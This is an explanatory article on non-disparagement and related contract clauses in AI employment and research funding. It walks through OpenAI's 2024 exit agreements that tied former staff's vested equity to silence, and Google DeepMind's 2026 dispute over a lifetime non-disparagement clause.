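# Non-disparagement and advance-notice clauses in AI employment and university funding

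## What do these clauses forbid, and how do they differ from secrecy and defamation?

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term in which one party promises not to say things that harm the other's reputation, usually even if those things are true. Employers put such clauses into the papers that staff sign when they join or leave and into the settlements that end lawsuits, and sponsors sometimes ask the same of the museums and universities they pay. A confidentiality clause, commonly called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, instead forbids a party to reveal specified information. An advance-notice clause requires a party to notify the other a set time before criticising it in public, but not to get its consent. A prior-approval clause requires consent before the party publishes or speaks.

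Non-disparagement clauses in the AI industry drew wide attention in May 2024, when journalists reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had made departing staff choose between signing one and risking equity they had already earned. People who have worked at an AI company, or whose research it funds, may know how carefully it tests its systems. A promise not to criticise the company can forbid them from saying that its testing is careless, as well as from airing ordinary workplace grievances.

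### From mildest to harshest

The four can fairly be ranked by what happens to a true criticism under each. An advance-notice clause is the mildest because it only delays the criticism. A confidentiality clause comes next. It can last for decades, but it covers only a particular body of information, so the speaker can still condemn the company on any other ground.

A prior-approval clause is harsher, since the other party can refuse. One sample in Law Insider's *Target publications Sample Clauses* requires the employee to get the company's written approval before publishing anything related to their work there. How harsh this is in practice depends on whether the company may refuse for any reason. In another Law Insider sample, from a contract between a company and a university, the university may not unreasonably withhold consent when the company wants to use its name in publicity. For disclosures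 that securities law requires, the company needs no consent and only has to send the university the text ten days in advance so that it can comment. One paragraph of a contract can therefore contain both a prior-approval clause and an advance-notice clause, for different kinds of speech.

The non-disparagement clause is the only one of the four that singles out criticism, and it includes no procedure for getting permission to speak. In *The Freedom to Disparage and Be Disparaged*, John K. Wilson (2022), a writer on academic freedom, argues that NDAs can sometimes be justified because they protect confidential information, whereas a non-disparagement clause protects only a reputation and discriminates by viewpoint. In 2023, however, an Australian judge accepted that a broadcaster had a legitimate interest in protecting its goodwill from a former employee's disparagement.

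The ranking assumes clauses of similar breadth and duration. A lifelong prior-approval clause covering everything about a person's work would restrict more speech than a non-disparagement clause that expires after a year.

### One sentence under each rule

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company and wants to publish this true statement: "The company released the model before its safety tests were finished."

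The company could not win a defamation claim. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and truth is a complete defence, as the employment lawyer Natalie Groot explains in Mintz's *Practical Policies* (2025), a law firm's podcast for employers. The company also could not win a defamation claim over "in my opinion the managers were careless", because that is an opinion. But a true statement can still break a non-disparagement clause, and Groot advises employers to draft the clause to cover opinions as well as facts.

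The engineer's critical sentence breaches a confidentiality clause if it reveals protected information, as it does if the test schedule was internal. A flattering sentence, such as "The company held the model back for a month to finish its safety tests," would also be a breach, because it reveals the same kind of fact. A non-disparagement clause allows the flattering sentence but may forbid the critical one, even if the company has already published every date in it.

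How certain that breach is depends on the drafting. In the Australian case, Peter van Onselen, formerly political editor at the broadcaster Network Ten, had left under a deed in which he promised not to disparage the company or make any statement that "may otherwise adversely affect" its reputation. Some months later he wrote a newspaper article about Ten's falling ratings and sales. According to *"You can't say that!" Testing the boundaries of non-disparagement clauses* (Fraser and Kovacs, 2023), he argued that the clause caught only bad-faith statements that went beyond fair comment. The judge rejected this because fair comment is a defence to defamation and the deed made no exception for it. But the judge also examined van Onselen's phrasing closely, and took disparagement to mean words that are slighting or that aim to bring discredit. Fraser and Kovacs therefore advise people under such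 clauses to avoid the subject or to write neutrally and without commentary.

The engineer's sentence is neutral in tone, so the engineer could argue that it does not break a bare promise not to "disparage". The engineer would have little to argue under a promise not to say anything that may hurt the company's reputation, because almost any reader would think less of a company that did what the sentence describes.

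The word "disparage" also has a narrower meaning in tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. There, a claim for disparaging a business succeeds only if the statement was false and caused a specific financial loss. LegalSifter, a contract-review company, warns that a court might read that meaning into a contract, and suggests drafting a ban on criticism instead. In Britain, the similar word "derogatory" carries less of this risk. Withers, a law firm, describes a case in which both sides relied on a dictionary definition under which a critical remark is derogatory whether or not it is true.

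Under a thirty-day advance-notice clause, for example, the engineer sends the sentence to the company and can publish it a month later, unchanged if the company has offered no correction worth making. The delay matters little if the model has been on sale for a year, but it could matter a good deal if the release is next week. Under a prior-approval clause, the engineer needs the company's permission to publish the same sentence, and the company may refuse.

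### What else the wording decides

The force of a non-disparagement clause depends heavily on whom it binds. A person who signs controls their own speech, but an institution speaks through everyone who works for it, so a promise by "the company" or "the university" raises the question of whose remarks count. Groot gives the example of an intern who complains in a bar about something that happened in the office and so puts the company in breach of an agreement the intern has never heard of. The law firm Clark Hill describes an appeal ruling that an institution's promise also covers its internal communications about the other party unless the text exempts them.

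For this reason institutions rarely promise as much as individuals do, even where the clause is nominally mutual. Groot prefers that the company promise only to instruct certain named people not to disparage the leaver; if they disparage the leaver anyway, the company has still kept its promise. Ferris State University in Michigan made this kind of promise when it settled with Barry Mehler, a professor it had suspended over a video he sent to students. Under the terms Wilson describes, Mehler received $95,000 and retired, and for three years could not criticise the university or any of its trustees, staff or agents. The university agreed only to instruct its president and one dean not to disparage him. When the sportswear firm Under Armour paid the University of California, Los Angeles, $67.5 million to end a sponsorship deal, the clause covered even private remarks by the university's top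 management but exempted students and other employees.

Mehler's three years were short for such a clause. Fraser and Kovacs note that courts will often enforce these clauses permanently. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that staff at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind objected in 2026 to a clause with no end date.

People normally get something in return for the promise, usually money in a settlement or severance agreement, though at an AI company it may be equity. Christine Savage, a New Jersey police sergeant who had sued her department for sex discrimination, settled in 2020 for $248,560.70 and continued employment up to her pension. Her clause covered statements about the parties' past behaviour. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Christine Savage v. Township of Neptune* (2024), it also contained a carve-out,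 meaning wording that exempts certain speech, for her testimony and statements in other legal proceedings. The court found the carve-out too narrow and held the clause unenforceable because state law protected her right to describe discrimination anywhere, including on television. Many carve-outs are meant to exempt protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from contract terms and retaliation. Such a carve-out might let the engineer make a report to a regulator but not repeat it in a newspaper.

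An employer that sues for damages over a breach has to show what the statement cost it, and Groot found only two recent Massachusetts cases with awards, one of about $10,000 and one closer to $100,000. Some contracts avoid this problem by fixing the sum in advance, known as liquidated damages. The law firm Littler reports that a Maryland appeal court upheld a figure of $185,000 in 2005. Courts can also order a person to stay silent. Wessel (2018) describes a Connecticut case in which such an order kept a dermatologist's former wife off a television programme. In van Onselen's case, the judge declared a breach but refused the order, seeing no real risk of another breach.

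A company can avoid most of this trouble with a clawback, which means taking back, cancelling or forcing the sale of pay or equity that a person has already earned. An employer seeking damages must go to court and prove its case, but after a clawback the former employee is the one who has to sue. Even a threat that no court would uphold can keep people quiet, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

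### Vesting, tender offers and the general release

Young technology companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or units that follow the value of the company. Employees earn this equity gradually by staying, and the portion they have earned is called "vested". If a grant of 4,000 shares vests evenly over four years, an engineer who leaves after three has 3,000 vested shares and loses the other 1,000. That loss is an ordinary result of leaving early, but losing any vested shares would mean giving up pay for work already done.

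Vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash because it has no public market. The holder generally has to wait until the company lists on a stock exchange, is bought by another company, or runs a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff can sell their equity to the company or outside investors. Carta, a firm that administers such sales, describes the usual process in *A founder's guide to the tender offer*. The buyer proposes a quantity and a price, the board approves, and the company sends out financial statements and a list of risks. Holders then have a fixed period to decide how much to sell. If they offer more than the buyer wants, each sells only part of what they offered. In Carta's example, an investor pays $40 a share. At that price, the engineer's 3,000 shares would sell for $120,000 before tax.

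US rules long required every tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. In April 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, cut the minimum to 10 business days for some cash offers. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that, for private companies, the shorter minimum applies only when the company is buying back its own securities.

The company also decides who may take part. Carta lists the usual limits: a cut-off date for vesting, the classes of share that qualify, and a maximum that can vary with the holder's relationship to the company. It asks founders to decide whether former employees may take part at all. A company can therefore have leverage over a former employee without taking away any vested shares, because it decides whether that person may sell.

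Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* puts OpenAI's 2026 buyback of shares from current and former staff at roughly $7 billion, after sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. Fortune (2025) notes that start-ups run these sales to reward staff and keep them from leaving. For someone who has already left, a sale may be the only chance to get cash for their shares for years.

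Separation agreements usually also include a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, for instance over a dismissal or an unpaid bonus, normally in return for severance pay. A release doesn't restrict speech, so an engineer who had signed nothing else could still publish the sentence about the safety tests. But the release and the non-disparagement clause tend to appear in the same document, in return for the same payment, and Groot names them as the parts of a separation agreement that employers care about most.

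### Where the clauses appear, and why

Non-disparagement clauses are most common at the end of a job. Shen (2024), a lawyer who argues against them in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, calls them standard in separation agreements, and Fraser and Kovacs find them almost universal in redundancy deeds and settlements of dismissal disputes. They are more contentious in hiring contracts, which people sign before they know what they might want to criticise. Current staff already owe their employer a duty of loyalty, so a clause signed at hiring matters most if it continues after they leave.

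In sponsorship deals, a non-disparagement clause limits what the other side may say and gives the sponsor an express ground for ending the deal. Green (2021), a British legal commentator, considers this unremarkable between private firms. Research grants more often contain publication review, which lets the sponsor read a manuscript before submission, normally to protect patents and confidential data. A model clause from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, allows 45 days for this review.

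People mostly want such terms for ordinary reasons. Those who settle a quarrel want it to stay settled, and the police officials whom Savage had sued argued that without non-disparagement clauses both employers and employees would settle less often. A clause can also protect the weaker party from attacks made in bad faith. Lawyers Weekly reports that Van Onselen asked for the clause in his contract because he feared that Ten would "hang me out to dry". Among the reasons a company that funds research may want to see a paper early, UIDP, a body that brings universities and companies together over research contracts, mentions patents that early publication could spoil and public reactions the company may need to prepare for. Notice also gives the company a chance to point out a mistake before it spreads. If the engineer were wrong, and the tests had finished the day before release, a week's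 notice would let the company produce the records.

These reasons are weaker when the party making the promise has a public role. In 2021 Channel 4 News revealed that the Science Museum in London had agreed, in a contract for Shell to sponsor its climate exhibition, to take care not to damage Shell's reputation. Green thought the clause was a mistake for both of them, because it was almost certain to become public and, when it did, it harmed Shell more than anything the museum was likely to have said.

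## How did OpenAI tie former employees' vested equity to silence?

A provision dating from 2019 required people who left OpenAI to sign a general release to keep the equity they had already earned. The release the company sent them also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and a ban on disclosing the agreement's terms. OpenAI backed down in May 2024, six days after the first press report.

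### The units and the company's power over them

OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) describes PPUs as profit-linked instruments with capped payouts. They vested on a schedule, as shares would. OpenAI did not publish the caps or the rules on when holders could sell.

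A holding company handled this equity, and its incorporation documents gave OpenAI wide powers over it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the documents on 10 April 2023. According to Vox, which obtained them a year later, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The company could cut a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". It also had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

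### What leavers had to sign

Under the exit letter, anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice-president of people, signed the letter.

A reader could not tell from that sentence that the release agreement OpenAI supplied also restricted speech. Departing employees had to accept those restrictions to meet the condition on their units.

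aysja (2024), in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main terms. The signer promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The words that mattered were "disparaging" and "derogatory", since defamation law already covered the other two. The signer also promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, the Vox report that first revealed the agreement, took the terms to forbid any criticism of the company for life. On that account even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach.

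The clause could be read more narrowly, since "reasonably calculated to harm" suggests that the speaker must intend harm. The engineer who wrote that a company released a model before finishing its safety tests could reply that the aim was to warn people. One former employee, who went on to work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, commented on the post that they had assumed something like this when signing. A clause that let OpenAI sue over true and reasonable remarks had seemed too absurd to be what was meant. But an engineer who relied on the narrow reading would have risked losing all their vested units and facing "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur" if a court disagreed.

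People also disagreed about a promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers, investors and others. aysja took it to cover almost anything that might hurt the business, as many regulations presumably would. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been bound by one of the agreements, argued it was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The post now includes a note about his objection.

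The leaver's only consideration, meaning what they received in exchange, was equity they had already earned. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed this agreement for the company. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court might well have refused to uphold the agreement, and the METR employee later received legal advice that all of it was probably unenforceable.

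The speech restrictions came before the threat to take equity. OpenAI was asking departing employees to accept them by 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit. One person who worked there that year had no equity, and the exit agreement contained no threat to take any. Kwon dated the equity provision to 2019.

### Seven days, and then a different threat

The exit letter allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the documents, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". The documents were long and complicated, and a week left little time to find a lawyer.

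Most people signed, but one former employee declined the first agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers without the threat to cancel his units. Unless he signed them, however, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged while it remained private.

Under the new threat, he would keep his units but have almost no way to sell them. He would have to wait for the company to go public or be acquired, and neither might ever happen. The METR employee recalled that OpenAI had not let holders donate their units or give them to a colleague. The company could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

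Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The answer addressed people who had joined a competitor, but not people who had refused to sign. It remained unclear who had authorised the letter to the former employee.

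The sums in these sales have since become very large. CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, says about 600 current and former staff sold shares in October 2025. They received $11 million each on average, and 75 reached the company's $30 million limit. Since former staff were among the sellers, OpenAI was not excluding everyone who had left. But most people would find it hard to ignore a threat of exclusion from a sale that large.

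### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

The agreement was itself confidential, so people who had signed it could not safely describe it. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress and resigned in April 2024. He wrote in an email to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He then refused to sign the exit papers, which left him free to criticise OpenAI and talk about the papers, although the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing internal information.

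In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024, Kokotajlo said his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. He had earlier written that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. The valuation is his own, and PPUs had no public market price.

The early reports are less clear about whether he lost the money. Piper wrote in May that he had to surrender it, while the later newspaper story described him as prepared to forfeit it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, and never would, which would mean he kept them. He left in April and Vox published its first report on 17 May, so if the 60 days ran from his departure, they had not yet expired. OpenAI's claim about the past could therefore have been true even if it was on course to cancel his units in June.

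The first report appeared the week Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had jointly led its "superalignment" team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders wondered why former staff said so little about the company, and Piper attributed this to the exit agreement. After publication, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this changed the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it did, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

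Her second report, on 22 May, was based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the important ones. It showed that Kwon's and Yoon's names were on the exit letter and that Lightcap had signed the restrictive agreement. All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents were Altman's.

### What Altman said he knew

Altman had replied to the first report in a post on X on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so from people who refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and called it one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him in running the company. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

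No one has produced a case of OpenAI cancelling vested units, so the first part of that reply may well be accurate. But it proves little about the threat, because a company does not need to cancel the units of people who sign.

Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to accept. Business Insider compared it with a document dated 10 April 2023, in which he approved the power that he said a year later he had not known about. He may have signed without reading every passage, since chief executives do sign long corporate documents on their lawyers' advice. But these documents set the terms on which OpenAI's staff held most of their pay, and they gave the company several ways to withhold it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly and sent an apology from Kwon for the distress it had caused.

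Kwon could less easily claim ignorance, because his name was on a letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence. He told staff in a leaked message that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that the long delay "is on me". He did not explain how the company came to put the condition in its letters, or why its representatives were still pressing people to sign within a week that spring.

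Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later made the accusation under his own name. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk argued that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. In a declaration attached to the brief, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. The Decoder reports that Markov based this on Altman's denial of knowledge and the documents with Altman's signature that surfaced afterward. Markov was drawing an inference from papers Vox had already published, and he did not describe hearing Altman discuss the clauses.

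Markov had reasons to favor either side. He worked for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but he told Goldman (2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had said about Altman. The judge refused to admit the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions before her.

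Musk's case reached a jury in the spring of 2026. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that under cross-examination, Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was trustworthy, and accepted that at times in his life he had not told the truth. Jurors also saw recorded testimony from a former board member, whom Piedmont Exedra names as Natasha McCauley. She described real doubts on the board about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Her testimony covered the period before November 2023, when the board dismissed him and he then returned. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the substance of his claims. The verdict did not settle what Altman knew about the exit papers, which has been unresolved since 2024.

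### What the release memo promised

On 23 May 2024, the day after the second Vox report, OpenAI sent a message to former employees and shared it with current ones. According to CNBC, which saw the text, OpenAI acknowledged that it might have told departing employees to sign a general release with a non-disparagement provision in order to keep their units. It said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the recipient had signed. It also said it would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the person might have agreed to. A non-solicitation term is a promise not to recruit the company's staff or lure away its customers.

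OpenAI added in a public statement that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

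The exception was probably small but affected some prominent people. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that Sutskever had a mutual agreement and that Anthropic's leaders probably did too. Hilton guessed that the exception covered the original group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and perhaps a handful of others who had been senior at OpenAI. If they were right, the people still bound by a non-disparagement clause included executives at one of OpenAI's main competitors, who could compare the two companies' safety work from the inside.

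Former employees received differently worded messages from OpenAI. Comments in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quote one version in which OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", and another that released the person only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. The first is weaker than a release because OpenAI could change its mind. The METR employee, who had received the second version, noted that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides, which left the legal force of an email from one side uncertain.

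OpenAI's message also did not mention tender offers. The company promised not to cancel vested units, but a holder could have kept every unit and still been unable to sell. Vox asked OpenAI to commit to not excluding anyone from a sale for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. Whistleblowers later cited the agreements in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

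### Who had been released?

Outsiders could not find out who was free to speak by asking, because the confidentiality term covered the agreement that contained the non-disparagement clause. Former employees still bound by the clause could not admit it, and those whom OpenAI had released from the clause but not from the confidentiality term could not safely say so.

The employee who left in 2017 wanted to acknowledge the release email publicly, but noticed that they were still barred from mentioning the agreement. They said nothing in public and instead asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to disclose that the agreement had existed, which it granted. Others may have had the same difficulty and not asked.

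aysja proposed a way round the problem, borrowed from internet companies. American security agencies can order a company to hand over customer data and forbid it to reveal the order. Some companies therefore post a notice that they have never received such an order, and take it down if one arrives. Readers can draw the conclusion without the company having to break the ban. In the same way, former OpenAI staff who were free of the clause could declare it on a public list, and the remaining silences would become more informative.

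The post appeared on 30 May 2024, a week after the memo, and its writers edited it in the following days. They counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed and only five who had publicly reported their release. According to a footnote, seven had reported that they were not subject to the terms, including Kokotajlo, who had refused the agreement OpenAI offered him.

The figure of 500 comes from a list of former staff, not a count of signatures. Several people on the first version of the list had never signed, including Geoffrey Irving, then research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had not offered Irving the agreement. Another person had left before any of their equity vested and had never been under the clause. The number who signed is unknown, but it was certainly lower than the number of names on the list.

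The five are also a poor measure of how many people OpenAI had released. Piper, who had been talking to former employees throughout, wrote in the comments that she was "quite confident" the company had withdrawn the contract widely. About half a dozen people she had spoken to before the memo all told her afterwards that they had been released, and she saw nothing they had in common that would have led OpenAI to single them out. She knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and had not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get it, but OpenAI released those who asked.

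aysja was not wholly persuaded, and the remaining doubt concerned particular people more than numbers. Some of the former staff on the list worked on AI policy or on testing AI systems, at government institutes among other places. A non-disparagement duty towards OpenAI would have been a serious conflict of interest in such a job, so it seemed odd that they did not simply declare themselves free. Hilton gave some ordinary explanations. People were still deciding what they wanted to say, or did not want to attach their names to a controversy, or had no wish to criticise OpenAI and so did not think their own position important. He also thought that some legal ambiguity remained. Piper's evidence makes a broad release much the likelier account, although it came from people who had chosen to talk to her and could not settle the position of any individual who stayed silent.

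### Since 2024

OpenAI's May 2024 promise covered its "standard" departure paperwork, so it may not apply to terms negotiated individually with senior employees who leave. A spokesperson told the New York Times in June 2024 that employees had several ways to raise concerns inside the company, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Kokotajlo and other current and former staff had just published an open letter objecting that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. The letter called for an end to non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies.

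OpenAI has also replaced its PPUs with standard equity. It converted them when it finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, on 28 October 2025. Since January 2026 it has granted restricted stock units, an ordinary form of pay at technology companies. But former staff still depend on the company for a chance to sell. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a former OpenAI researcher, surnamed Ho, who had just started a company and still held vested OpenAI equity that he could not sell. He called it a "huge proportion of my net worth" and was anxious about what would happen to it.

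A dispute in autumn 2026 concerned confidentiality rather than disparagement. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the stated grounds a pretext. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

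Within days, all three criticised OpenAI in a public letter that also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Anyone who had signed the 2024 exit agreement would have risked their equity by publishing such a letter. Under the 2023 incorporation documents, OpenAI could have reduced a dismissed employee's vested units to zero without giving a reason. If OpenAI keeps its public promise never to take away vested equity, people it has dismissed are protected as well as those who resign.

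## What have Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies asked their staff to sign?

OpenAI presented its non-disparagement clause to people who were leaving. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, some British staff had signed papers containing such a clause before or during their employment. Some of them found it only in October 2026, after a colleague resigned and described it to the BBC.

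### A British clause with no end date

The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, a Polish account of that reporting, the duty not to criticise Google continued indefinitely after an employee left.

24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same story, says many staff signed as a condition of getting the job. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, found the clause in a confidentiality agreement dated 2024, so Google may have used it in more than one document. Nobody outside the company knows how many people have signed it. Journalists have written only of "some" or "many" signers, and the London office has about 1,200 staff.

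Kirsch had resigned earlier in October over Google's military work. On 21 October he posted the clause on X, writing that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures. He also said he had complained about it in September in a formal protected disclosure, and that nothing changed. If so, Google had a written objection to the clause weeks before any journalist asked about it.

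Even without an exemption in the contract, section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act voids any term that would stop a protected disclosure. But an employee who reads only the contract will find a ban with no exceptions.

### Two people who spoke anyway

Sofia Liguori, the engineer whose interview revealed the clause, had worked at DeepMind for three years, using machine learning to help electrical grids route power. She criticised Google when she spoke to the BBC on 21 October, although she said that in principle she could not do so "for the duration of my life". She had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, including Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government.

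Kirsch objected mainly to a contract from earlier in the year that lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". The contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports his view that Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and little ability to see them.

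The obstacle for Liguori and Kirsch was the non-disparagement clause. Journalists had already covered both contracts at length, so a confidentiality clause would have left the two free to make most of these criticisms, as long as they revealed no internal details.

It is debatable whether what Liguori and Kirsch said counts as a warning about AI safety. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* points out that Liguori thought attention to "rogue" models let company leaders avoid responsibility for decisions they were making now, and that she was not mainly worried about a future system turning on humanity. Kirsch's concern is closer to the usual meaning of AI safety, since he argued that current models were not robust enough for military use. Under a clause that exempted only "safety concerns", Kirsch would probably have been free to speak, but Liguori might have needed a lawyer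 to find out whether she was.

The clause evidently did not stop either of them, and Google does not seem to have policed it closely. Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026, where banners included "No Gemini for Genocide", and remained an employee until October, though Google may not have known that she was an organiser. In July, Alex Turner, a research scientist who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, published a blog post about his own resignation. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, he wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign a classified deal of this kind, and that it then did. It is unclear whether Turner had signed the clause.

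All of these people had left or were willing to leave. The two current employees who spoke to the Post did so anonymously because they feared action by the company. Liguori told the BBC that her colleagues were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", and that they felt watched. That fear is about jobs and promotions, so removing every non-disparagement clause at Google would not end it. Google says that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

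### What the staff asked for

After the interview, British staff checked their own contracts, and dozens of people discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised it openly, and others posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. One of the Post's two interviewees doubted that Google could enforce the clause and therefore thought its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". An employee quoted by NDTV said that people could often learn about the technology's harms only from those who work on it.

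Current staff wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts as well as new ones. They wanted legal certainty, which a manager's assurance could not give.

Spider's Web notes that employees who criticise their employer are not necessarily impartial. They may misjudge a risk, not know the business reasons for a decision, or simply dislike a choice that the company was entitled to make. This is true of some critics, but it is a better reason for Google to answer them than to forbid criticism in advance, because the clause also covers well-informed critics. Google's separate confidentiality terms already protect its technical secrets.

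### Google's two responses

On Friday 30 October, a Google executive told staff in the internal discussion that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires to remove the part of the clause that applied after employment ended. It is unclear from "recently" whether Google was responding to Kirsch's complaint or the press coverage, or had made the change before both.

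The two responses help different people. Someone who left last year still has a lifetime ban in their contract, but also has an executive's word that Google will not use it. A current employee on an older contract has the same assurance for after they leave, but the clause applies in full until then. Someone who joins under the new terms may criticise Google after leaving. Neither response lets staff criticise the company publicly while they work there, a restriction most employers would expect even without a clause.

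Neither response changes an existing contract. The new terms bind only the people who sign them, and a contract normally changes only when both sides agree. Under English law, releasing someone from a term also generally requires either something in return or a deed (a formal signed document). The executive's message was Google's statement of its own intentions. If Google changed its mind, a former employee who had spoken out in reliance on the message could ask a court to hold the company to it, and might well win. But they would be defending a claim, probably without access to the internal platform where the message appeared, and the case would depend on its exact wording. Courts also sometimes let a party withdraw such a promise after giving reasonable notice.

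Google could settle the matter by sending each person a short letter, signed as a deed, that cancels the clause. OpenAI wrote to its former staff individually in 2024, though its emails left some of the same doubts. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause against leavers, it would lose very little by cancelling that part. It may have ordinary reasons not to, such as differences between contracts or lawyers who dislike giving up any right in bulk. When IBTimes UK covered the dispute, Google had not said whether it would amend current agreements. No amendment was publicly known by the start of December.

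### The union vote

A union may give staff another way to change the clause. DeepMind employees in London had been trying to unionise since before the clause became news, mostly because of the military contracts. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in May, they gave Google ten working days to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, or to agree to mediated talks. They also asked Google to restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google made that promise after a staff revolt in 2018 and removed it from its website in February 2025.

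The talks that followed went badly, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, quotes a union officer's complaint that management had treated the staff's demands as a "box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. By 1 December a vote was approaching, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Steinhorn spoke to two organisers, who hoped that more than half of the office would vote and that most voters would be in favour.

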